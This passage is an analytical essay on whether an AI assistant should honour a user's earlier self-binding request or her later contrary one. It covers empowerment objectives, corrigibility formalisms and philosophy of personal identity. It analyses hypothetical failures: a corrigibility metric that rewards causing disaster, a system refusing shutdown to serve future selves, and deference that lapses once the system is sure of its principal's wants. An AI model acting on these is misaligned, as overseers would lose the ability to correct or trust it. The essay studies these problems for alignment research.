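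Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses better actions more often, but doesn't always choose the best one. Another parameter, which they set to 5, controls how strongly it favours better actions. With the Friday scores above, it opens the account about 77% of the time and otherwise keeps it locked. Ana's lock then raises her chance of a Friday without betting from 50% to about 61%. This helps her somewhat, but it happens because the assistant sometimes chooses the lower-scoring action.

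This problem arises because Ana's power on Monday depends partly on what the assistant will do on Friday, so the assistant's plans for Friday affect its reward on Monday. An assistant with an ordinary objective doesn't have this problem, because its later plans don't affect its current reward.

### Committing the assistant

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to bind itself on Monday. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) partly supports this remedy. This successor paper derives the measure from axioms, and with one parameter set to 1, the measure gives the same reward for the same probabilities of success. One of the paper's propositions states that a robot able to bind itself at the start can do no better than to commit to the plan that would score highest if it made no commitment.

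The proof assumes that plan is what the robot would do anyway. In Ana's case the two differ, so the argument has a gap. The proposition covers only a perfectly rational person, which excludes Ana's habit, but the same conflict can arise for a person without habits.

Suppose Ana wants the option of having the account closed for good, which only the assistant can do. She can give or withdraw the instruction from Monday to Thursday, and the assistant carries it out on Friday. The three possible goals are to have the account closed, open with a bet on Friday, or open without one. If the assistant will obey, she can reach all three on each of the first four days, for a reward of −0.30 a day. If it won't, she can reach only two, for −0.47 a day. Over the five days, obeying totals −1.84, averaged over the three goals, and refusing totals −2.33. But on Friday, closing the account scores −1 and leaving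 it open scores −0.47, so an assistant that hasn't bound itself refuses to close it.

The 2026 paper notes that the robot's policy influences its reward, and links this to research on "performative" reinforcement learning, in which rewards change with the policy. The paper's main suggestion, that such a robot will want to make commitments, still holds despite the objection, which arguably strengthens it. But the commitment worth making is to a plan the robot would otherwise drop.

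The paper's result about obedience rests on the same assumption. A robot may ask a person to confirm an order before carrying it out, in case she gave it by mistake. With an error rate of 10% and a patient person, it asks once. (In the 2025 version it asks twice, because the waiting is discounted differently.) After the confirmation it obeys, but only because in the model it commits to obeying before the order arrives. Confirmation also catches mistaken orders but not changes of mind, since if Ana wants to bet on Friday, she will confirm it as often as the assistant asks.

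With a real commitment in place, the assistant passes the test. After Monday's request, its only available action on Friday is to keep the account shut, and without the request it opens the account. This is consistent with the two-premise argument, which covers only requests that leave nothing behind but a record of themselves, because Monday's request also removes one of the assistant's actions. But opening the account on Friday still scores higher under the objective, so any way around the lock would count as an improvement. The approach therefore works only if the assistant cannot undo the lock.

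A lock like that also keeps the account shut after Ana's reason for the block has gone, as in the variant where the landlord has already collected the rent. Heitzig and Potham's framework allows more flexibility, since an assistant can bind itself to a conditional plan. They describe an assistant that has several buttons and labels each with a different plan, choosing the labels so that together they serve as many of the person's possible goals as they can. One label might read "shut until the rent has gone out", which would suit Ana in both variants. Whether the assistant would offer it depends on whether the list of goals separates protecting the rent from avoiding bets altogether. If the list contains only "bet" and "no bet", the assistant has no reason to mention the rent.

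### Protection without a request

The assistant might also keep the account shut through reasoning that Heitzig and Potham apply to another case. They consider a robot that can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds slightly to her power, because it gives her one more outcome she could bring about. Taking it would leave her with almost no power. The robot weighs the small gain against the chance of the large loss, and in their worked case it hands over the pill only if the probability that she takes it at any given step is below about one in a million.

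The earlier calculation about next month's rent has the same form. Such reasoning could favour the lock even on Friday, so the assistant would not need to bind itself. But the result depends on the predicted probability that Ana harms herself, not on whether she asked, so a person who asked for a block gets the same treatment as one who would resent it.

The 2026 paper mentions a compromise that would give the request some influence. The assistant could form beliefs about which goals a person actually has, and weight each goal in the sum by its probability. In the habit example, staying shut beats opening on Friday if the assistant is more than about 57% sure that Ana's real goal is not to bet. Monday's request is evidence for that, and her message on Friday night is evidence against it. Heitzig and Potham would let the designer adjust how fast the assistant learns and unlearns these beliefs.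 Friday's message outweighs Monday's request if the assistant learns quickly, but not if it learns slowly. Setting the speed therefore means deciding how much an earlier wish should count, and the measure of power gives no basis for that decision.

### Two selves as two people

The conflict between Monday and Friday resembles one between two people who share an assistant that serves only one of them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the most direct evidence on that case. The paper defines a bystander's disempowerment as the cumulative drop in her effective empowerment when a trained assistant replaces a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

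The experiments took place in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each kept walking to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant trained only on the user's empowerment. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the condition. The rate varied considerably with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. According to an accompanying theorem, the bystander loses overall if the assistant favours actions that help the user at her expense and these losses outweigh her gains elsewhere.

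The definition applies directly to Ana's case. Her later self is the user, her earlier self is the bystander, and the reference is an assistant that honours Monday's request. Suppose that on Monday she is equally likely to ask for the block or not. With the reference assistant, her choice fully determines whether the account is shut on Friday, so it carries 1 bit. With an assistant that always opens the account, the account is open on Friday whether or not she asked, so her choice carries 0 bits. In the grids, too, a bystander's different moves can end in the same place once the assistant has rearranged the boxes.

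The definition applies equally to the later self. If the assistant keeps the account locked after Monday's request, asking for access on Friday leads to the same evening as not asking, so the later self loses one bit. Disempowerment in this sense means that one self's choice has stopped mattering, but it doesn't determine which self should have had the choice.

With two separate people, a designer can respond by giving the bystander some weight. The paper mentions but doesn't study an objective of that form. The weight has an effect because the bystander keeps acting, so the assistant can always still change her future influence. Ana's earlier self has no actions left by Friday, so an assistant that looks only forward calculates zero influence for her, whatever weight the designer chose. This brings back the inconsistency from the earlier example. The weight helps only if the assistant fixed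 its policy on Monday.

Heitzig and Potham's rule for dividing power between people doesn't settle the matter either. They chose ξ = 1 so that nobody's last choice between two options could be traded for a gain to one other person. If the two selves counted as two people, and each could reach two goals for certain, the rule would forbid the lock however much it helped the earlier self. With the gambling habit, the later self can reach only one of her goals reliably, and the rule narrowly permits the lock. The outcome depends on how reliable Ana's self-control is on Friday, not on whether she asked for the lock.

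The two selves also share a bank account and a landlord. If the later self loses the rent, the same person faces the landlord on Saturday, whereas in the grids what happens to the bystander does not affect the user. Some economists would even deny that there are two parties. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, present their model as a consistent account of the preference reversals that other economists explain by time inconsistency. In their account, Ana is the same person on Friday as on Monday, with the same ranking of evenings and a temptation that takes effort to resist. If they are right about her, locking the account spares her that effort and disempowers no one else.

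## Why should an assistant follow today's instruction over yesterday's?

An assistant could also ignore measures of power and do what Ana says, but her two instructions conflict. Most people would expect the assistant to follow the later one, just as a diner who orders tea and then asks for coffee instead should get coffee. But if the assistant always follows the later instruction, Monday's request is not a commitment, because Ana can cancel it on Friday. Whether the rule allows exceptions depends on the reason for it.

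### Obedience as a form of correction

One reason is corrigibility. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose only goal is to keep a principal, the person they act for, able to understand, guide, modify and stop them. Such a model would treat itself as a flawed tool that somebody may need to fix. (Ram Potham is Heitzig's co-author, and Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

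Obedience is supposed to follow from this goal. In one example, a principal tells the system to draw cats. Her spoken commands are part of her power to correct the system, so disobeying even one of them would reduce that power. A foolish system might miss this and reason that cat pictures have nothing to do with her power to correct it.

Potham and Harms also want to test whether a trained model puts a new directive ahead of a conflicting earlier one. A corrigible system clearly has to respect yesterday's commands, but it should follow today's when the two conflict. The test assumes this priority, which Harms could not explain in 2024 and listed among the open questions. Another question on that list is closer to Ana's situation: how could a corrigible system support someone who wants to want to stop gambling?

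### Power as the difference that one's values make

Harms had tried to turn corrigibility into a formula. It starts from a measure of power that, unlike channel capacity, takes account of how much a person values each outcome. Let *v* be a set of values drawn from a fixed distribution *Q*, which favours simple values and ignores what this particular person wants. Draw a second set, *v′*, independently. In circumstances *x*, someone with values *v* takes action *a*, and someone with values *v′* takes action *a′*. Her power is then

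$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(d)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v(d')\big], \qquad d \sim P(D \mid x, v', a), \quad d' \sim P(D \mid x, v', a')$$

Here *d* and *d′* are the resulting outcomes, and *v* scores both. She acts on *v* in the first term and on someone else's values in the second, so the difference is what she gains by acting on her own values. In both terms, anything that responds to her values other than through her action, such as a servant reading her face, responds to *v′*, so *v* can affect the outcome only through her action.

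Harms's example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time, and her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time. The food she gets is worth 44.5 to her on average. If she ordered according to randomly drawn values, it would be worth 13.3, the average of the three foods. Her power with these values is the difference, about 31. Perfectly reliable servants would raise it to almost 57. Servants who read her body language and bring pizza whatever she orders would reduce it to zero, because her orders would make no difference, even though she would always get what she wants. Ana would be powerless in the same sense if an assistant kept her account shut because it had correctly predicted that she would regret betting.

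Harms fixed *Q* in advance because, if the formula used a person's probable values instead, the system could raise its score by making those values more random.

The corrigibility of a policy π is the gain in power that it brings, compared with a policy π₀ of doing nothing, multiplied by a second factor:

$$C(\pi) = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{power}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\text{power}]\big) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

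The second factor compares the values the person probably ends up with under each policy. It equals 1 if the values are the same and falls towards 0 as they diverge, which is meant to deter brainwashing. Harms admitted that the factor was much too strict, since it would discourage a system from even talking about the history of philosophy. It would also count against an assistant that helped Ana lose her taste for gambling, even if she had asked for that help.

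### An average over the days

People's values change, so Harms divided the person into time slices, each with its own values and actions. Every slice gets its own gain in power, $g_t$, and its own similarity factor, $\text{sim}_t$. The simplest way to combine them over *T* slices is to average:

$$\bar{C}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} g_t(\pi) \times \text{sim}_t(\pi)$$

This is not a present-capacity objective. A slice's values can concern any time, so Monday's Ana still counts after Monday is over. Harms saw that such an average could make an early command permanent. If somebody's first command was to turn everything within reach into paperclips, the system would always have a reason to continue, however often she later said she had changed her mind. He was unsure whether this was "a blessing or a curse", because it would also protect a command to make the world good from a principal who later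 developed a brain tumour.

Suppose the assistant can only open the account or keep it shut. On each day, independently of the other days, Ana is equally likely to value either result at 1 and the other at 0, and her request shows which she prefers. If the assistant follows one day's request, that day's slice gets 1 instead of the ½ that chance would give her, so her power is ½. If Ana makes one request on Monday and another on Friday, obeying either gives one slice a power of ½ and the other a power of 0. The average is ¼ in both cases, so the formula doesn't favour the later request.

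If Ana also makes a request on Wednesday, obeying any single day's request still gives a total power of ½. Under majority rule, each request decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each slice has a power of ¼ and the total is ¾. The average is therefore higher when the assistant follows a majority vote among Ana's days. In this example the first request keeps its weight, although later ones can outvote it.

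Harms found other faults in a system that serves all the slices. It might refuse to shut down early, because that would deprive later slices of an obedient machine, or refuse to spend resources that a later slice could want. Evidence about what the person will want would not change its behavior, because *Q* treats her later values as if they could be almost anything.

### Weighting the present, and what it costs

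Harms rejected the average and shifted the weight towards the present. A real system has to work out what time it is from clocks and memories. The probabilities that it gives to the possible times, $p_t$, can serve as the weights:

$$C_{\text{now}}(\pi) = \sum_t p_t \; g_t(\pi) \times \text{sim}_t(\pi)$$

On Friday night, an assistant with a working clock puts nearly all the weight on Friday, so it opens the account. This produces the priority Harms wanted, but only because he built it into the weights, and it doesn't explain why the present should get more weight.

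Harms worried that the change went too far in the opposite direction. He suggested spreading the weights over nearby times, or adding a penalty for manipulating earlier and later slices. Spreading the weights would do little to help Ana, because a small weight on the past never changes the outcome when the choice is all or nothing. If Monday had a weight of 10% and Friday 90%, obeying Friday's request would still score 0.45 and obeying Monday's 0.05.

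A reader raised a different worry, that a system serving only today's principal might alter itself today so that it kept serving her instead of the person she would be tomorrow. Harms replied that a corrigible system would point out this possibility and ask whether she saw it as a flaw. Under the formula, he thought, the outcome depended on what her action conveyed. The system would alter itself if her action showed that she wanted it to put her above all her future selves, but not if it showed that she wanted the system to stay responsive to her later self. He conceded that an order to make paperclips could cause trouble if almost everyone who would ever give it valued nothing else.

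This reply lets Ana bind herself. She is the present principal on Monday, so if her request conveys that the block should hold even if she later asks to lift it, the assistant will bind itself on Monday. But "block the account on Friday" is ambiguous, because someone might say it whether they want a block they can't reverse or just a default they can change later.

She would also have to ask for this, not just wish for it. In another exchange, Harms imagined that on Monday he wanted his Tuesday self to want to want to exercise, but did not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thought a corrigible system should ignore his preference about his Tuesday self and follow his instructions, even if his distrust was unjustified. The system could help shape his later values if he told it to.

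### The subtracted term

In 2025 Harms withdrew the formalism because of a flaw in its second term, the one with the minus sign. Suppose for simplicity that a person's action fully reveals the values behind it and that the system controls the outcome completely. The system then chooses a function *f* of two inputs, the values it has detected by other routes and the values that her action expresses. Her power becomes

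$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\,\big]$$

The two inputs always match in the subtracted term, so a system can raise its score by making the world terrible whenever they match and obeying her action whenever they differ.

We can see the size of the incentive by adding a third outcome to Ana's Friday, a disaster that she would value at −10 whatever else she wanted. An honest assistant gives her what she asks for. When *v* and *v′* differ, which happens half the time, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. When they agree, it is 0, so the average is 0.5. A ruinous assistant causes the disaster whenever the inputs match. When *v* and *v′* differ, the difference is 1 − (−10) = 11. When they agree, both terms are −10 and cancel, so the average is 5.5. But in real life people usually ask for what they value, so this assistant would cause the disaster on an ordinary Friday.

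Harms considered dropping the subtracted term. Without it, the system would have a reason to act on typical values whenever an instruction was unclear, perhaps by accumulating power until the person clarified it. He decided to keep the formalism only as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is a promising target.

The flaw is in how power is measured at a single time, so fixing it wouldn't settle how to weight different times. Later work hasn't obviously settled this either. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, calls Rubi Hudson's "corrigibility transformation" perhaps the clearest recent advance. In Hudson's method, a system predicts the reward it would get if it could block a change to its goal without penalty, then receives that reward when it accepts the change. This removes its reason to resist Friday's correction, but it doesn't determine how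 much Monday's request should count.

### Apples on Monday, oranges on Tuesday

An essay on the forum LessWrong that Harms reviewed in draft approaches his question without a formula. In its example, a principal tells her agent on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday she tells it to buy oranges instead. The essayist tries to explain why the agent should buy oranges.

Even a spoken command takes time to arrive, so an agent that served only the present principal, and ignored the past, would never do anything. That can't be why it should follow today's instruction over yesterday's. The agent also can't just assume that she still endorses whatever she hasn't cancelled. That would turn commands into evidence about what she wants, and a system could find better evidence elsewhere, for example by examining her brain. Once it was sure of what she wanted, it would have no reason to listen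 to her, even if she ordered it to shut down. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Perhaps today's instruction takes priority because the present principal exists and the past one doesn't. Some philosophers of time think the past principal exists too, and it would be strange if the choice of fruit depended on refuting them. The proposal would also strip every earlier command of authority, even those nobody has contradicted.

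The present principal usually has more information than the past one, but this doesn't explain why the agent should follow today's instruction, because people forget things. A student may know less in the summer than she did in term time, and her agent should still follow her summer instructions. If having more information gave a principal authority, the agent could also refuse today's request because tomorrow's principal will know even more.

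A narrower version of the argument is stronger. On Tuesday the principal can know what she commanded on Monday, but on Monday she can't know for certain what she will command on Tuesday. Still, the agent should buy oranges even if the principal has forgotten why she wanted apples. The narrower version is also weaker in Ana's case, since she made Monday's request precisely because she expected Friday's.

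Another possible reason is responsiveness. Unlike a note left by an earlier self, the present principal can answer questions that the note's writer didn't foresee and can confirm who wrote it. This is a good reason to ask Ana on Friday whether anything has changed since Monday, but it doesn't explain why the agent should follow the note at all.

The essayist finally considers commands as exercises of a continuing authority, like laws. A law against murder doesn't weaken with age or need daily renewal. When two laws conflict, courts apply the principle that the later law repeals the earlier one. One justification, which the essayist credits to the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, is that the legislature presumably knew of the earlier law and meant to overrule it.

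The essayist doubts that this justification supports only the later command. Monday's principal also knew that a conflicting command might come, and her order to buy apples was itself a correction, since the agent wasn't buying any. Peter Suber raised a related difficulty about statutes. The fact that statutes can change other statutes doesn't by itself explain why only the newer one can repeal the other by implication, or why it is so hard to write a statute that protects itself against later repeal.

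The doubt is stronger in Ana's case than in the fruit example. Someone who orders apples today isn't trying to overrule tomorrow's order for oranges, but Ana meant her Monday request to overrule Friday's. If a command gets priority because it is intended to overrule another, both of her commands have priority.

### Five rules for conflicting commands

The essayist finds no complete explanation, and so compares five rules an agent might use and asks which would leave it corrigible. The table adds what an agent following each rule would do with Ana's account on Friday night. It covers both the history with Monday's request and the one without it, in which the account is shut anyway.

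| Rule | If she asked on Monday | If she didn't | Essayist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: each command overrides earlier ones | Opens | Opens | Corrigible |
| Past-favouring: commands from a chosen earlier time count most | Stays shut | Opens | Corrigible, unless that time is too remote |
| Delayed: as standard, but each command takes effect late | Stays shut until the delay ends | Stays shut until the delay ends | Corrigible, unless the delay is extreme |
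| Time-neutral: all commands count equally | Tie | Opens | Not corrigible |
| Reverse: each command overrides later ones | Stays shut | Opens | Not corrigible |

Averaging over time slices led to the time-neutral rule, which gives each slice's instruction an equal vote. The essayist rejects it with an example in which someone orders apples every day for 364 days and then, when their price soars, orders oranges. Under the rule, she would have to repeat the new order 364 times before the agent bought any oranges. In an earlier piece, the essayist points out that if four committee members vote for one option and then a fifth votes for the other, the fifth shouldn't prevail merely by speaking last. But when one person expresses those five preferences in the same order, the agent should probably follow the last, perhaps after checking that she means it.

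Surprisingly, a past-favouring agent can be corrigible, provided the favoured time moves forward so that every correction eventually takes effect. An agent that always favoured what she wanted at noon on one fixed date would never accept a change, and the essayist calls that clearly incorrigible. Favouring the past is also the only rule in the table that both keeps the agent corrigible and lets Monday's request make a clear difference on Friday.

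However, a moving date would serve Ana badly. Suppose the assistant gives most weight to what she said four days ago. It keeps the account shut on Friday, but the following Tuesday it opens the account because of Friday's message, when she may no longer want to bet. It also buys the wrong fruit for four days whenever she changes her shopping list. Monday's request deserves special treatment because of what it asked for, and a rule based only on the age of commands treats it the same way as an order for apples.

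### Correcting the assistant or changing one's mind

The essayist concludes that corrigibility requires the principal to remain able to correct the agent, so a later command must eventually prevail over an earlier one. It doesn't strictly require priority for the present. The essayist acknowledges the objection that this argument may assume what it was meant to prove by favouring the principal's later self over their earlier one.

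Part of the answer is that only someone who can still act can retain an ability, so the criterion favours the later self without assuming that her wishes matter more. Harms (2026), in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, puts similar weight on keeping correction possible. He used to think that a corrigible system whose principal died should finish any order in progress and then shut down. He now thinks it should stop acting but keep listening, because someone can then correct it more easily if it is wrong about the death.

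But correction is meant to repair the system's mistakes, and on Friday the assistant has made none. It understood Monday's request and carried it out. Ana wants to undo her own decision. Corrigibility gives the assistant a strong reason to comply at once if she says she meant the other account, because then she is correcting the assistant, but a much weaker reason if she says she feels like betting.

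Potham and Harms would resist this distinction. In the cat pictures example, the mistake the principal corrects is that the system isn't drawing cats, so for them any new command is a correction. One advantage is that the system never has to decide whether its principal is correcting it. A system that could dismiss an order to stop as a change of mind would be dangerous. The drawback is that the ability to correct the assistant becomes an ability to overturn any arrangement at any moment, which is more than the essayist's criterion requires.

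Under that criterion, a delay is acceptable if it isn't too long, but the essayist doesn't know where the limit lies. It may depend less on the number of hours than on whether anything irreversible happens during the delay. If the account stays shut until Saturday, Ana misses an evening's betting but can still bet the next day, whereas she may lose the rent if the assistant opens it. If she had asked the assistant to stop a mistaken payment instead, even an hour's delay could be too long.

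Potham and Harms apply the same reasoning to a smaller case, in which an imagined agent finds a refrigerator door open. The agent closes it, because spoiled food can't be restored, whereas the principal can always let the food get warm later, and then tells her what it did. An assistant using the same caution might keep Ana's account shut for a few hours while it checked with her, but it would do so whether or not she had asked on Monday.

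### A command to ignore later commands

A delay represents Ana's commitment only if she asked for it. For example, she might tell the assistant on Monday to disregard anything she says about the account until Saturday. The essayist asks whether a command can bind an agent this way, and whether an agent that obeyed would still be corrigible, but leaves both questions open.

If the assistant refuses on Monday, it disobeys Ana to protect her power to command it later, but if it accepts, it will have to disobey her on Friday. Harms leaned towards acceptance in 2024, when he wrote that corrigible agents should ultimately obey even commands that predictably disempower the principal or make the agent less corrigible. On this view Ana can bind her assistant, although it would probably warn her first.

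How much she gives up depends on what the command covers. An order to ignore her permanently on every subject would end her ability to correct the assistant's later mistakes. A block on one account for one night leaves almost all of that ability intact, since she can still shut the assistant down, change its other instructions, or tell it that it has blocked the wrong account. The essayist uses "empowerment" in a similarly narrow sense, for abilities such as correcting the agent and shutting it down.

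A formal design could make the same distinction. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives so that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one, and it lists deference separately from preserving access to the off switch. Refusing Ana on Friday would violate the deference objective, but it wouldn't have to affect access to the switch. To allow the refusal, a designer would still have to write an exception into the deference objective, stating which earlier commands can suspend it and for how long.

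The exception would also have to specify what the assistant may listen to before Saturday. If it ignores everything it's told about the account, it can't learn that the landlord has already collected the rent. But if it listens for new facts, it has to judge on Friday night whether Ana is reporting a fact or making an excuse.

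## When does an earlier preference have a claim against a later one?

The assistant needs some idea of what has happened to Ana since Monday before it can tell a fact from an excuse. At least three things could lead her to send the same message on Friday night.

She may have changed her mind, either because she learned something, as in the variant where the landlord has already collected the rent, or because her values changed. Perhaps she spent the week thinking and concluded that a bet on a Friday is a pleasure worth some risk. Or she may be tempted, and on Saturday she will again think what she thought on Monday. Or she may have lost the capacity to decide, at least for that night, because she is very drunk or has a high fever.

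If Ana has changed her mind after careful thought, Friday's message is a serious reason not to follow Monday's request. If she is tempted, she is in exactly the situation she made Monday's request for. If she has lost the capacity to decide, Friday's message isn't a decision, so there is no later decision to weigh against Monday's request. Medical advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them once they can't decide for themselves, are the familiar example of this last case.

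English law distinguishes temptation from incapacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate her choice. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity under the Act. If Ana knows that she may lose the rent money and bets anyway, she would usually still have the capacity to make that decision.

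### The same message for different reasons

Some changes of mind are easy to check. If Ana says that the landlord has collected the rent, her bank statement will show whether that is true. When there is no such fact to check, the assistant has to rely on less direct signs.

One sign that an earlier preference has a claim is that it reverses as an event approaches. Parfit (1984) discusses a bias towards the near, which can lead someone to prefer the smaller of two rewards once it is close. If Ana wants to bet every Friday but is glad every Tuesday that her betting is blocked, temptation is a more likely explanation than a change of mind.

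Another sign of a real change of mind is whether the wish lasts. Suppose that half of Ana's Friday messages come from temptation and half from a real change of mind. Suppose also that a wish that comes from temptation lasts until morning one time in five, and one that comes from a real change of mind nine times in ten. If she still wants the account open at breakfast, the probability that she has changed her mind rises from 50% to about 82%. But the assistant can get this evidence only by keeping the account shut until Saturday, so it has to follow Monday's request for a night before it knows whether it should.

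Ana's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that temptation often changes what people judge to be best, as well as what they want. A tempted Ana may sincerely believe that one small bet is sensible and have plausible arguments for it.

A recent change can also be genuine. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares two lifelong atheists who call for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill does so because he is terrified of dying. Brenda does so because she found God on a trip to the Vatican, where she went to see Michelangelo's *Pietà* every day. She was then in a car accident on the way home. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his old values but fear is keeping him from acting on them, whereas Brenda has new ones. Someone who knew only that a dying atheist had asked for a priest couldn't tell the two cases apart.

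According to Pettigrew, temptation involves an inner conflict that someone who has simply switched values wouldn't feel. The assistant could ask Ana whether she feels torn, but she has an obvious reason to say no.

### Desires that have gone

Suppose the assistant somehow knows that Ana's values have really changed. Her preference from Monday might still matter, even though nobody holds it any more.

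Derek Parfit raised this question about his own life in *Reasons and Persons*. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He did lose the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide anything based on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew reports that Brandt used this as an objection to the kind of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's desires.

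Parfit's remark about conditions applies to Ana's request for a block. Most everyday wishes are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who books a table for eight o'clock, for example, wants dinner only if she is still hungry then. Parfit's wish to be a poet didn't have that condition, and Ana's wish goes further, because she wanted the block specifically in case she stopped wanting it. So the assistant can't dismiss her Monday request as expired, but that doesn't show that the request gives anyone a reason to act on Friday.

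Parfit also described a case that favours the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. She promises to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to do so. Parfit thinks she should still refuse, because the man asking is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already suggested that different views of personal identity support different moral claims.

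An assistant that agreed to Monday's request is in a similar position to the wife. But Ana on Friday shares nearly all her memories, beliefs and aims with Ana on Monday. By Parfit's reasoning, she is the same person the assistant made its promise to, so she can cancel it. His argument therefore protects a commitment best when someone changes deeply over decades, and hardly at all against one bad evening, which is what Ana needs protection from.

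### One moment at a time

Earlier attitudes have even less authority in Brian Hedden's theory. He defends two theses in *Time-Slice Rationality*, where a time-slice is a person at one moment. The first is that the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on those you have at other times. The second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

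Hedden imagines a woman who steps into a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is her. Yet Hedden argues that to work out what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe, we only need to know what evidence she now has. He concludes that rational requirements shouldn't mention personal identity. He also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective, and that a person's perspective consists of her present mental state.

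That paper is about belief, but Hedden (2017) makes the general claim that how you are at other times plays no special role in what rationality requires of you now. DiGiovanni's newsletter essay *Against dynamic consistency* applies the idea to action, arguing that the later you should choose what is best from your later perspective, even if your earlier and later choices together leave you with an avoidable loss.

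On this view, Ana's bet can still be irrational, but only because of something wrong on Friday. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* describes Carrie, a student who wants a degree and knows what it takes but can't keep to the aim. Hedden would look for a fault in Carrie at a particular moment, whereas the natural complaint is that her attitudes are too unstable. Similarly, Ana might be ignoring something she still wants on Friday, such as keeping her home.

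Ana's judgement on Monday can also count as advice. Hedden thinks people should defer to those they regard as experts. If Ana believes on Friday that she thought more clearly about gambling on Monday, she has the same reason to listen to her earlier self as to a sensible friend. She has this reason only while she believes that, and temptation may well change her opinion of her earlier judgement too.

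Hedden's theory also leaves open what an assistant owes her. If the two selves are related as two people are, a promise to one might still bind the assistant if the other objects. But that would follow from a moral theory about promises, and Hedden's theory is about rationality.

### Plans that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, gives earlier decisions more authority because plans are useful to us. We have limited time and knowledge, so we settle some questions in advance. Once we have a plan, we can work out how to carry it out and rule out options that don't fit. We couldn't do this if we reconsidered the plan at every moment. For cases of temptation, Bratman suggested that, roughly, Ana should keep to her plan if she would later be glad she had kept it and would regret having dropped it.

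Holton's account fits Monday's request even better. For him, a resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. She is weak-willed if she revises it too readily. It can be rational for her not to reconsider it, because if temptation has already shifted her judgement, thinking honestly about it would lead her to give in. But if the resolution no longer serves its purpose, for example because the rent has already been paid, she has good reason to think again.

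But Ana has already reconsidered by the time the assistant receives her message. Holton's advice was for her, and she hasn't followed it. An assistant that holds her to the resolution is doing something she could have done herself and didn't, so it needs her permission as well as a theory of willpower.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor*, adds a condition that makes this harder. He argues that a past decision gives a person a reason to ignore the usual balance of reasons and do as she decided, which saves her from deliberating again. In his first statement of the idea, which he goes on to refine, she may rely on this reason only if she has grounds to believe that she would reach the same conclusion afresh. Ana could meet this condition when she is merely busy, but if she is tempted and her judgement has shifted, she would reach a different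 conclusion and so could not rely on her past decision just when she needs to, unless "afresh" means with a clear head.

Bratman's appeal to later gladness faces the difficulty that people often come to approve of whatever they have done. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who wants a child but has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, and waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that child and be glad she had it, but this is a poor reason for not waiting. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry about nudges, that the person nudged may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed her values. A one-night block is unlikely to change Ana's values, so her expected relief on Saturday is fairly good evidence. If an assistant kept her away from betting for ten years, her thanks would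 be weaker evidence.

### Averaging over one's selves

Pettigrew's own theory treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the group and should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

$$V_G(a) = \sum_s P^a(s) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U^a_{s,i}$$

Here $P^a(s)$ is the present self's probability for state *s*, supposing she does *a*. $U^a_{s,i}$ is how much self *i* values the result, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each state. Pettigrew averages only the utilities and uses the present self's beliefs, because if she is rational, they already take account of what she learned earlier.

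Suppose that Ana's values really have changed and that the result of each action is certain, so only the inner sum matters. On a common scale, Monday's self values a shut account at 10 and an open one at 0. Friday's self values them at 2 and 10. Two sets of weights give opposite answers:

| Weight of Monday's self | Weight of Friday's self | Account stays shut | Account opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
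| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

The answer switches when the weight of Monday's self passes four ninths, or about 44%.

The weights make no difference in the other situations. If Ana is only tempted, on Pettigrew's account of temptation her Friday self still values a shut account at 10 and an open one at 0, so keeping it shut scores 10 whatever the weights. If the landlord has collected the rent and she wanted the block only to protect the rent, both selves prefer an open account. So the assistant must know whether it faces temptation, new information or new values before it can put numbers into the formula.

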